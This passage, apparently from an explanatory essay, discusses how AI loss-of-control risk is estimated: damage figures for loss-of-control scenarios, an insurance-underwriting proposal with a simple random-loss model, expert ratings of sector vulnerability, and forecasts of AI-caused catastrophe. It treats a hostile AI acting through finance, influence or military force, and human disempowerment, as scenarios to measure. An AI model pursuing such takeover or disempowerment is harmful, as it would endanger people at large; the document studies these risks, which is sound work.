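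The estimates that assume pragmatic efforts are hard to use for choosing policies. The researchers deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, so one expert may have imagined a few company tests and another a strict new law. The experts evidently thought ordinary precautions would help, but the researchers didn't ask which ones would work.

### Putting a price on a scenario

Stix and colleagues estimated how much damage 12 loss-of-control scenarios would do, but not how likely they are. They chose the scenarios they found concrete enough to assess. They estimated that the one involving large-scale conflict would cost $5.5 trillion, within a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop.

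The $5.5 trillion figure is the midpoint of the $1 trillion to $10 trillion range, a natural choice if every cost in that range is equally likely. If a cost between $1 trillion and $2 trillion were instead as likely as one between $4 trillion and $8 trillion, half of such wars would cost less than about $3.2 trillion. Either figure applies only to a war of a certain size, since an all-out nuclear war would cost far more and a brief clash far less.

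Financial damage is also a poor measure of how permanent a harm is. A loss of control that cost almost nothing at first might be permanent, while even a very expensive war can end. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their report because it was too uncertain to fit their method. Their monetary estimates are therefore least useful for judging disempowerment, which might happen while the economy appears to prosper.

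Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group of people write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and that insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. Officials or companies would then use the combined results, and the process would repeat as people thought of new scenarios. A federal terrorism insurance programme in the United States already does something similar by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack with radioactive material.

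In the simplest version of their model, disasters occur at random, and the total loss by time $t$ is

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of disasters so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from each one. The expected total is the average number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. Suppose a $5.5 trillion conflict happened on average once in 500 years, a rate invented for the example. The expected loss over a decade would be 2% of $5.5 trillion, or $110 billion. At once in 5,000 years, it would be $11 billion. The price of the scenario is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself show how much to spend on prevention.

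This simple version assumes that one disaster doesn't make the next more likely or more expensive. Bank runs and wars spread, so the assumption is a bad one for them, and Carpenter and colleagues later use a more general model. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the model's details, is that an analyst who counts only past losses will put the cost of an event that has never happened at zero, however plausible it is.

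Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because a vivid, detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Underwriters would still be guessing, since they have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. But they would have to put a number on a particular chain of events and explain that number, which is harder than giving a single figure for "doom". Carpenter and colleagues think this could reduce both excessive fear and complacency.

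### Comparing the three channels

None of these estimates isolates a hostile AI acting through finance, influence or military force. Deriving one from the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks would require guessing what share involved military force and a hostile AI, because no source gives those shares. The figures also can't be added up by channel, because a cyberattack on banks during a war, for example, would belong to several channels.

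Experts in the Delphi study rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to AI risks. They judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall, which closely matches the three channels. In the information sector, they were most concerned about disinformation and loss of privacy; in finance, about fraud, security flaws and system failures; and in national security, about weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

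When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 22.1% included disinformation and influence. No risk was in the top three for 30% or more of them. The list had no separate entry for a financial crisis, so these results can't be used to compare finance with the other two.

The newest forecasts are more closely related to these channels, but they still don't measure the risk from each one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of the LEAP panel, whose members forecast financial losses from cybercrime and democratic decline in the ten largest economies. Both can get worse without a hostile AI. The panel also forecast catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, first from any cause and then only those directly caused by AI. Asking for both helps catch mistakes, because a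 forecaster's figure for AI should not be higher than their figure for all causes. But a financial collapse or a successful influence campaign might contribute to such a disaster without directly killing anyone, so even a perfect forecast of deaths would not show how much each channel contributed.

A sector's vulnerability is different from the probability of a catastrophe. Experts can reasonably call finance highly vulnerable without expecting it to collapse, because banks face fraud every day and are well practised at absorbing the losses. Nuclear forces may go decades without a serious incident, but a single failure could kill more people than bank fraud ever has.
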